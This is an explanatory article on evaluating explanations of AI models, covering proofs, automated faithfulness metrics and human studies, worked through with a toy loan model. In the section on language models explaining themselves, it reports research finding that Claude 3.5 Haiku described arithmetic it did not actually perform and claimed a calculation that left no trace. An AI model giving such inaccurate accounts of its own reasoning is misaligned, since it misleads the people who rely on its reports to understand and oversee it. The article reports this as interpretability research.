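# Evaluating Explanations of AI Models: Proofs, Automated Metrics and Experiments with People

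## What an explanation of a model is, and three ways to evaluate one

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a trained model produced a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. A bank customer might want to know why a loan application failed, and a developer might want to find the fault behind a wrong diagnosis. In XAI, an explanation is the information about the model that such a person receives. Researchers have never agreed on a stricter definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still found no consensus on what counts as one.

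Much of the field works on post-hoc explanations, which are computed for models that are already trained and were not built to be readable. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is explicit and small enough for a person to follow its rules directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. Nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models.

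A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, so researchers need to check it. A developer can compare a model's predictions with what actually happened, but real-world data contain no correct explanations to compare with, as the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out. Researchers therefore evaluate explanations in one of three ways: they prove that an explanation has some stated property, compute a score for it automatically, or give it to people and measure whether it helps. It is harder to establish whether success on one of these evaluations predicts success on another.

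### A model with eight possible inputs

Mathematically, a trained classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of feature values, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, f(x). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses this definition for both decision trees and neural networks. An explanation of the model describes only this function, so if a lending model makes bad decisions, an accurate explanation describes how it makes them.

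A small invented lending model will serve as the example. It takes three yes/no features of an applicant, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (I), low debt (D) and long residence at one address (R). It computes the score

s = 0.1 + 0.6·(I or D) + 0.2·R,

where "I or D" equals 1 if the applicant has at least one of the two, and it approves the loan when s is at least 0.5.

| Steady income (I) | Low debt (D) | Long residence (R) | Score s | Decision |
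|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |

Steady income and low debt are interchangeable, and having both raises the score no more than having one. Long residence always adds 0.2 to the score but never changes a decision, because the score is at most 0.3 without I or D and at least 0.7 with either. Readers can see all this in the formula, so the model needs no post-hoc explanation. It is useful as an example because they can check any explanation of it against eight rows. A model with thirty yes/no features would need more than a billion rows.

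### Types of explanation

The applicant in the last row has all three features and a score of 0.9. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to that output. It needs a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. The natural choice here is the applicant with none of them, who scores 0.1, so the attribution must divide a difference of 0.8. One reasonable division is 0.3 for steady income, 0.3 for low debt and 0.2 for long residence. These numbers sum to the whole difference, a property called additive completeness. The even split between income and debt is a convention, because either feature alone would have added the full 0.6.

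A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, that would have received a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They meant such explanations for people who want to act on a decision or contest it, and the explanations require no knowledge of the model's internals. For the applicant with all three features, the nearest counterfactual changes both steady income and low debt to "no", which lowers the score to 0.3. Changing only one of them leaves the approval in place. An applicant with none of the three features has two equally near counterfactuals, because gaining either steady income or low debt would bring approval. Wachter and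 colleagues expected such cases and recommended offering several counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most helpful one.

A sufficient subset is a set S of input features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. Bassan and colleagues write the condition as f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z. This means that if the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take their values from any z, the class stays the same. With continuous features, researchers commonly require this only within a stated range, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) does. All the features together are trivially sufficient, so researchers look for small subsets. For the applicant with all three features, {I} and {D} are each sufficient. Both are correct and as small as possible in this case, but they have no feature in common.

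Attributions, counterfactuals and sufficient subsets all describe how outputs depend on inputs. A circuit, by contrast, is a set of components inside the network that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by activation patching. As the software toolkit paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, they run the network on an ordinary input, replace one component's internal value with the value it takes on a contrasting input, and measure how much the output changes. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and causally sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it has values from a corrupted run. Researchers often count a circuit as faithful when it passes both tests.

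Suppose a small network computes the loan score with one internal unit for "I or D" and another for R. Switching off the income-or-debt unit makes the network decline everyone. Overwriting the residence unit with its value for another applicant changes no decisions. So the income-or-debt unit is the circuit for the decision, although it does not reproduce the score. A network with different wiring could have the same eight-row table but a different circuit.

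A real language model can compute an answer in a surprising way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is "near 92", and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model filled in the year of a journal citation. When the researchers swapped in the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account of the circuit implied. The method studies a simplified replacement model that only approximates the original, and the researchers report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

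A language model can also explain itself in words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, and it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced its computation on that same prompt, they again found the two parallel paths. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, but learned to do it separately, through training on the answers. Written reasoning sometimes matches the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the written intermediate step inside the model. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one.

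### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

The carried 1 is a convincing but false explanation. Writing about language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the now standard distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. They thought that high plausibility combined with low faithfulness might be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning.

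Usefulness, meaning whether an explanation helps somebody do a task, is a separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. More generally, any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanations are faithful. The benefit is narrow, though, because the same highlights would not help a developer find out which words had caused an error.

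Conversely, Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to a model but useless to the person who receives it, if it calls for a change to their age or race. In the loan model, "you would qualify with a steady income" is true for the applicant who has none of the three features, but it is little help to someone who cannot find work this year and could have paid off a debt.

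In the loan model, the attribution of 0.2 to long residence is faithful to the score but misleading about the decision, because long residence never changes the decision. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on which aspect of the model it is supposed to represent, so a researcher has to name that aspect before anyone can test the explanation's faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think a useful explanation usually has to be faithful. They allow an exception where a user only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output, which is the task in the highlighting example. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and that better task performance is no evidence of faithfulness either. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, each with its own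 assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simpler than the model could be faithful everywhere, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

### The three levels of evaluation

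Moshkovitz and colleagues sort evaluation into three levels, and each supports a different form of claim.

A property guarantee is a proof that an explanation, or a method for producing explanations, has a precisely defined property under stated assumptions. The claim has the form "the property holds for every input in this range". For example, {I} is a sufficient subset for the applicant with all three features because, if I is 1, then "I or D" is 1, so the score is at least 0.7 whatever D and R are. This proof uses no data, and no further applicant can overturn it. A guarantee also doesn't require a full theory of deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of counterfactuals that provably change few features, or only features that can change, even when the model is complicated. A proof does not show whether anybody benefits from the explanation.

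Functionally-grounded metrics are scores that a program computes on real models and data without human participants. They support claims of the form "the score on this dataset is x". One common metric, fidelity, is the share of cases in which an explanation gives the same decision as the model. For example, the rule "it approves people with low debt" matches the loan model's decision in six of the table's eight rows and fails for the two applicants who have steady income without low debt, so its fidelity is 75%. Fidelity also depends on the data. The same rule for the same model scores 95% on the records of a bank where only five of 100 past applicants have steady income without low debt.

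The third level, empirical evaluation with humans, tests whether people do a concrete task better when given an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues want such studies to measure performance on the task rather than whether participants find the explanations plausible, satisfying or faithful. One possible task is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input.

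An explanation could do well on the proof level and badly here. For example, a participant might see the attribution for the applicant with all three features (0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, on top of a baseline of 0.1) and then have to predict the decision for someone with low debt only. Adding 0.1 and 0.3 gives 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the participant predicts a refusal, but the model's score is 0.7 and it approves. The attribution satisfies additive completeness exactly, yet it has led a careful reader to the wrong answer. A participant who had seen the sufficient subset {D} would have got it right. This is arithmetic about an invented model, and only an experiment can show how real people use either explanation.

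### What changed from the 2017 scheme

The three levels rework an older and still better-known classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who sorted evaluations by how much they involve people and real tasks. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do a real task or part of one. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the experimenter counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested comparing the results with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks, which makes it cheaper and allows more participants. Their examples include forward simulation and asking people which of two explanations is better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses "some formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for explanation quality", such as how few features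 an explanation contains.

The 2017 paper had no separate category for proofs. Later readers grouped them with automated scores. For example, *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) described functionally-grounded methods as focused on "proving mathematical properties" and, in the same passage, as using mathematical tests. The 2026 scheme splits the functionally-grounded category into proofs and automated scores, and merges the two categories that involve people.

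| What the evaluator does | Category in the 2017 scheme | Level in the 2026 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Proves that a property holds | Functionally-grounded (as Speith and Langer read it) | Property guarantee |
| Computes a score without participants | Functionally-grounded | Functionally-grounded metric |
| Tests lay people on a simplified task | Human-grounded | Empirical evaluation with humans |
| Tests experts on a real task | Application-grounded | Empirical evaluation with humans |

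The split is a clear gain, because a theorem about every input and an average over a dataset fail in different ways. The merger is more debatable. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for real models, real data and stakeholders with concrete goals, which is close to the old application-grounded standard. A laboratory study of lay people on a toy task hardly meets that standard, and asking people which of two explanations they prefer does not meet it at all. The older labels are also still in use. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), a proposed template for documenting metrics, has a "grounding level" field with the three 2017 categories as its options. "Functionally-grounded" therefore has a wider meaning in some current papers than in others.

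Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers treat the levels separately when they should form one pipeline. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already called it "essential" that the types of evaluation inform each other, and wanted performance on automated proxies to reflect performance in real settings. They recommended functionally-grounded evaluation chiefly for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated, or for methods still too immature for such experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues add a procedure for connecting the levels, which they call task-grounded objective evaluation. In it, researchers test how well an automated metric predicts human performance on one specific task.

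Coroama and Groza (2022), whose classification Moshkovitz and colleagues present alongside the 2017 one, separate subjective from objective measures, a distinction that cuts across both schemes. A study with people can produce either kind of measure, although some classifications come close to equating "objective" with "automated". A participant's rating of an explanation on a five-point scale is subjective, while their accuracy in predicting the model's next output is objective, at least as psychologists use the word. The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. Speith and Langer warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which people report that an explanation has helped them and then answer questions about the system wrongly.

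## Proofs that an explanation has a property

Proving that an explanation of the loan model has a property takes a line or two. For neural networks, such proofs need special software and sometimes take hours of computing for a single explanation. So far they work only for networks far smaller than today's leading models.

### Axioms for feature attributions

The attributions for the applicant with all three features (0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula for them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used attribution method, treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

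The formula needs a value v(S) for every set S of features. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use the standard choice: v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take their values from reference data. Feature i then receives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features and S runs over every set that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the features in S. The first is a weight. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

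With the applicant who has none of the features as the only reference, the calculation for steady income has four rows.

| Features already present (S) | Weight | v(S) | v(S) with steady income | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Low debt | 1/6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Long residence | 1/6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Low debt, long residence | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

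The last column sums to 0.3. Low debt gets 0.3 by the same calculation. Long residence gets 0.2 because it adds 0.2 to every set and the weights sum to 1. The three values add up to 0.8, which is the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the baseline's 0.1.

That last equality is additive completeness, which the literature on Shapley values calls efficiency. It is one of four axioms, along with symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that always add the same amount. The null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never adds anything. Linearity requires that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their attributions. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four, so anyone who accepts them has to split the 0.6 evenly between income and debt.

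The axioms hold for exact SHAP values, but these are hard to compute. In a model with n features, each feature's value requires 2^(n−1) sets of features, which is four for the loan model and more than 500 million for a model with thirty features. Exact computation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. Most SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets. Boetius and colleagues point out that these estimates can be inaccurate where features interact strongly, and that researchers could check them against exact values only on toy networks or simpler kinds of model.

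Their algorithm computes lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain the exact value, then tightens them. In the loan model, steady income adds between 0 and 0.6 to any set, so its Shapley value must lie between 0 and 0.6. The algorithm then splits the sets into those that contain low debt and those that don't. Steady income always adds 0 to the sets with low debt and 0.6 to the others. Each group carries half of the total weight, so both bounds become 0.3 after this one split. A real network needs many more splits, in the worst case exponentially many, but a user can stop at any point and still have a correct interval. Boetius and colleagues report exact values for search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could handle, and these values can be used to test the sampling methods.

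### Sufficient subsets and the order of removal

A sufficient subset comes with a stronger guarantee than an attribution, because holding its features fixed guarantees the model's decision. Researchers want small subsets, and they define "small" in two ways. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. It is cardinality-minimal if no other sufficient subset has fewer features.

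The standard way to find a subset-minimal one is to remove features and verify. The algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. If the remaining set is still sufficient, the feature goes for good, and otherwise it stays. For the applicant with all three features, and the order income, debt, residence, it runs as follows:

1. Drop steady income. The set {D, R} still guarantees approval, so I goes.
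2. Drop low debt. With only R fixed, an applicant with neither income nor low debt scores 0.3, so D stays.
3. Drop long residence. {D} alone guarantees approval, so R goes.

The result is {D}. If the algorithm tries removing low debt before steady income, the result is {I}. Both are cardinality-minimal because the empty set is not sufficient, and only the order of removal determines which one the applicant sees.

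The order in which features are tried can also affect the size of the explanation. Suppose the bank approved anyone who had a steady income, or who had both low debt and long residence. For the same applicant, trying to drop income first would lead to {D, R}. That set is subset-minimal, because neither feature alone guarantees approval, but {I} is half its size.

### How a verifier checks a network

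For the loan model, each check only involves reading eight rows. A network with continuous inputs has no finite table, so we can instead use a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a property, such as "the decision stays the same". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes three possible outcomes: a proof that the property holds over the whole range, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit.

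Verifiers compute bounds on the model's score. With steady income fixed at 1, the score lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so approval is certain. With only long residence fixed at 1, the score lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The threshold falls within this range, so the bounds don't show whether approval is certain, and the verifier divides the problem into cases. In the case with neither steady income nor low debt, the score is exactly 0.3, which is a counterexample to the claim that long residence guarantees approval.

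For a network, the verifier computes such bounds layer by layer. The bounds are usually wider than the true range because the verifier replaces each nonlinear unit with a simpler approximation that is guaranteed to enclose it. Where the bounds are too wide, the verifier splits a unit's behavior into cases and handles each one separately. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is linear in each of the two cases. The number of cases can double with every split, so verifiers need time limits.

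Remove-and-verify makes one such check for every feature. Dropping many features at once would be faster, but it can be unsafe. In the loan model, either steady income or low debt can be dropped safely, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) adds up the most each feature in a group could contribute towards changing the decision. If the total is smaller than the model's safety margin, the whole group can be dropped at once. The method then recomputes the bounds for the remaining features and repeats.

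*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* covers only neural additive models, which apply a separate small network to each feature and sum the outputs. Because the features do not interact, the algorithm can calculate how far changing each one could push the sum towards a different prediction. It ranks the features by this effect and, starting with the smallest, lets as many vary as it can while still guaranteeing the prediction. The features that stay fixed form a provably cardinality-minimal explanation.

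The table gives average results from both papers. The earlier methods return subset-minimal sets. FAME's figures include a final run of VeriX+, the previous leading method, so its sets are also proved subset-minimal.

| Model and data | Earlier method: features kept, time | 2026 method: features kept, time |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, breast cancer records | 16.3, 637 s | 4.0, 36 s |
| Additive model, credit data | 3.8, 408 s | 3.8, 133 s |
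| Additive model, home-loan data (HELOC) | 9.5, 250 s | 5.6, 318 s |
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 280, 14 s | 224, 14 s |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 160, 57 s | 114, 34 s |
| Fully connected network, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 313, 56 s | 333, 9 s |
| Convolutional network, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 338, 185 s | 322, 138 s |

The gains are uneven. On the home-loan data the new algorithm is slower, and on one traffic-sign network FAME is six times faster but its sets are larger. The speedup of up to 25 times that Boumazouza and colleagues report compares FAME without its final step, at 7.4 seconds, with VeriX+, at 185 seconds. Without that step, FAME produces a set that is certainly sufficient but that nobody has proved minimal. The order of removal also matters in practice. On the home-loan data, the earlier method kept 15.6 features when it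 tried removing them in their listed order and 9.5 when it ranked them by sensitivity.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* tests whether trying many inputs could replace verification. Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to between five and seven seconds. But when the verifier checked the resulting subsets, only 31% were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home-loan data. The sampled subsets were also smaller, with about three features on average, so they would have looked like better explanations without that check.

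### The cost of the smallest subset

Finding a cardinality-minimal subset is inherently hard. It requires determining whether some set of at most B features guarantees the same decision for every input that matches the applicant on those features. For a neural network, checking a single candidate set is already NP-hard, and the number of candidate sets is enormous. Problems of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which theorists believe is harder than NP. Finding a smallest sufficient subset for a general neural network is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class.

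Neural additive models avoid this hardness because their features never interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again even if each component of the model can combine at most a fixed number of features. They conclude that the worst case requires exponentially many verifier calls, but the theorem rules out only a polynomial number of calls, and only under the standard assumption that Σ₂ᴾ is harder than NP.

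Refaeli and colleagues also found two ways around their result. One is to allow interactions only within small, separate groups of features. The algorithm can then treat each group as a single component and find the smallest subset with a number of verifier calls that grows only linearly with the size of the model. It found smaller subsets than remove-and-verify on all nine datasets. On the home-loan data, it kept 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for two versions of remove-and-verify, and took about 12 minutes instead of about 50.

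The other way is to require a stronger condition, called "strong sufficiency". Suppose one component of the model combines income with debt and another combines debt with residence. Under strong sufficiency, the decision must stay the same even if low debt is 1 in one component and 0 in the other. No real applicant could have both values, but allowing them lets the verifier treat each component separately. A strongly sufficient subset is always sufficient, though it may contain unnecessary features. In the experiments, these subsets were the smallest on only four of the nine datasets, but the algorithm was the fastest on eight.

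All these models are small. De Palma and colleagues write that for ordinary networks, researchers can compute provably minimal subsets only up to about 20 to 60 ReLU units. They also tried a convolutional network with about 230,000 units, giving the verifier 60 seconds per check. For images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an explanation took more than seven hours and kept about 731 features on average. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every feature was kept only because its check had timed out, and none had been shown to matter.

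De Palma and colleagues respond by separating the features that the verifier could not decide from those with a proved effect. Their algorithm lets the undecided features vary along with the irrelevant ones, which makes counterexamples much easier to find. On average over the same three images, it took under two hours and kept 733 features, 467 with a counterexample and 266 undecided. The combined set is slightly larger, but a reader can see which features have a proved effect and which were kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

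### Guarantees from a sample of cases

Sometimes an auditor can't inspect the model's internals or run a verifier on it, and has only a list of inputs, predictions and explanations. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) worked out what an auditor can prove from such a list. They define two measures. In both, x′ is another input drawn at random from those the model receives in practice.

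Consistency is the probability that x′ gets the same prediction as x, given that it gets the same explanation:

m_c(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ).

Sufficiency is the probability that x′ gets the same prediction, given that the explanation of x is also true of x′, whatever explanation x′ actually received:

m_s(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ ).

Suppose the bank tells the applicant with all three features that the reason for approval was long residence, and gives that reason to nobody else. Consistency is a perfect 1, because no other applicant gets the same explanation. But four of the eight possible applicants have long residence, and the model approves only three of them, so sufficiency is 0.75 if all eight are equally common.

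This sufficiency is a weaker version of the sufficient subset. A certified subset allows no exceptions within its range, while a sufficiency of 0.98 allows two in a hundred. The score also depends on who applies. If every long-standing resident in the bank's records also had a steady income or low debt, the misleading explanation would score 1. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this effect with census records, which they split into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with rules, was the most consistent of four methods in one population, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other. An auditor therefore has to measure faithfulness again whenever the population changes.

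There is also a trade-off between how reliable a rule is and how many cases it covers. For one person in the census data, a loose setting of Anchors produced a rule that applied to 7,438 records and had an estimated sufficiency of 0.95. A strict setting produced a rule with an estimated sufficiency of 0.98, but it applied to only 1,690 records.

To estimate either measure, the auditor takes each sampled case, finds the other cases in the sample that share its explanation (or, for sufficiency, those to which its explanation applies), and computes the share with the same prediction. The average over all cases is the estimate. A case with no companions counts as zero. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the mean squared error is at most ε if the number of samples is at least

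(number of possible explanations) · (12/ε) · log(3/ε).

The number of samples needed depends mainly on the number of possible explanations, so an auditor can check a method that sorts cases under a few dozen reasons but not one that gives everyone a different reason. The constants in the formula are very conservative. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and a typical error of 0.1 (so ε = 0.01), the formula requires about 14 million samples. In the researchers' experiment, about 4,300 samples were enough to get an estimate of 0.9 for a tree whose true consistency was 1.

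If every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough to estimate consistency and sufficiency reliably. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explanation methods that look identical on any finite sample, although one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5. A milder form of this problem appears in their experiment with film reviews. A method that highlights every word in the review is perfectly consistent by definition, because the same text always gets the same prediction. Its estimated consistency was 0, however, because no two reviews were the same. Highlighting the most influential word scored 0.69 for consistency, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37.

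For SHAP, the proof and the estimate differ in the same way. Additive completeness implies perfect consistency, because two inputs with the same attributions must have the same output when those attributions are added to the baseline. But the attributions are long decimals that almost never repeat, and the estimated consistency on six datasets was between 0 and 0.03. Rounding the attributions raised it to 0.95 on the census data but left it at 0 on a chess dataset. An auditor who knows how SHAP works can rely on the proof, but one who sees only the attributions has to round them and so measures a coarser explanation than the one people receive.

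### Attributions that survive small changes

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can completely change an attribution's map of important pixels, even when the model's prediction stays the same. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) prove, pixel by pixel, which parts of a map are safe from this well-known weakness.

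Their method adapts randomized smoothing, a technique for protecting classifiers. In its original form, a program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is much more common than any other, a small change to the image cannot alter the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains the first tight proof of how large a change can be without altering the result. Randomized smoothing makes no assumptions about the structure of the network, so unlike a verifier, it works for very large networks.

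Anani and colleagues apply the vote to explanations. They reduce each attribution map to two values, 1 for the top K% of pixels and 0 for the rest, and recompute it for many noisy copies of the image. If a pixel gets the same value in more than a share τ of the copies, the method certifies it as important or unimportant, and otherwise it abstains. The certificate holds for every change to the image whose total size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) is below

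R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.17. On the scale that the 2019 paper uses, a total change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. A radius of 0.17 therefore covers a change of about 43 levels in one pixel, or a little over one level in each of a thousand.

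Stronger noise or a stricter vote increases the radius, but stronger noise degrades the model's performance, and a stricter vote leaves more pixels without a certificate. Earlier certificates gave one number for a whole image, such as a minimum overlap between the old and new sets of top pixels, and a few unstable pixels could lower it. Pixel-level certificates show which parts are stable. Anani and colleagues used them to compare 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, including a transformer. They found the best balance in LRP, which passes the output back through the layers, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the output.

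The certificate applies to the smoothed, two-valued map, not the original one, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence because it comes from random samples. A larger problem is that a method can easily be stable without being faithful to the model. For example, a method that always marked the centre of the image would earn a certificate for every pixel. Anani and colleagues therefore also measure whether the model's confidence falls when they delete the certified pixels, but this is an automated score, not a proof.

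### Circuits with certificates

A proof about a circuit has to show that a few internal components reproduce what the whole network does. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample with a continuous range of inputs and defines two guarantees.

A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in small regions around the chosen examples, while the components outside the circuit are held at constant values, such as zero. A circuit is patching-robust if, on the chosen examples, its output stays within δ of the full network's for any values of the outside components that some input in a specified range could produce. Patching robustness addresses a common criticism of circuit research, that setting components to zero is arbitrary and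 may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

In the small network that computes the loan score, the circuit for the decision was the income-or-debt unit. With the residence unit fixed at "no", the circuit's score is 0.2 too low for applicants with long residence and exact for everyone else. The circuit is therefore input-robust over all eight applicants if δ is 0.2, but not if δ is 0.1.

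Ordinary verifiers check one network at a time, but these guarantees require comparing two, so Hadad and colleagues combine the two into one network. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the two halves get separate inputs, and the copy receives the values of the full network's components outside the circuit.

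The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, as in remove-and-verify. One version accepts a removal if the circuit still agrees with the network on sampled inputs, and the other only if the verifier proves agreement over the whole continuous region of inputs. Both versions were run on small image networks, including one for TaxiNet, a dataset from earlier verification research, and every circuit was then tested over that region.

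| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: components | Sampling: robust | Certified: time | Certified: components | Certified: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

The 100% is guaranteed by construction, since the algorithm never accepts an uncertified removal. The experiment shows how often the usual method fails, and that avoiding those failures takes only one to three extra components on average. The certified search is much slower, though, taking about 13,000 times as long on CIFAR-10. Results for patching were similar. When Hadad and colleagues set the outside components to zero or to their average values, between 33% and 63% of the usual method's circuits were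 robust, and the certified circuits were about the same size or smaller.

Minimality is harder to establish for circuits than for input features. A sufficient set of input features stays sufficient when another feature is added, but adding a component to a working circuit can break it, because components may cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which one component alone computes the right answer, and two others each add the same disturbance. A circuit of all three works, since the disturbances cancel. Removing any one of them breaks it, so a search that removes one component at a time stops there, even though the first component alone would be enough. They prove that this search always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if the circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching range includes the input range, and any mixture of component values from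 that range also counts as possible.

The circuits in the table all come from image networks that researchers use for verification contests, not from language models. Their components were single neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the other images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and they expect their method to scale only as fast as the verifiers do.

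### The choices behind a proof

The choice of which property to prove can matter more than the proof. For example, the table shows three Shapley value attributions for the same applicant, and all three satisfy all four axioms.

| Output to explain | Reference applicants | Steady income | Low debt | Long residence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The one with no features | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
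| Score | All eight, equally weighted | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Decision (1 = approve) | The one with no features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Long residence is the least important feature in the first row, the most important in the second and irrelevant in the third. In the second row, most of the reference applicants already have a steady income or low debt, so these features do little to distinguish the applicant. The axioms cannot determine which row the applicant should see, because that depends on what the applicant wants to know.

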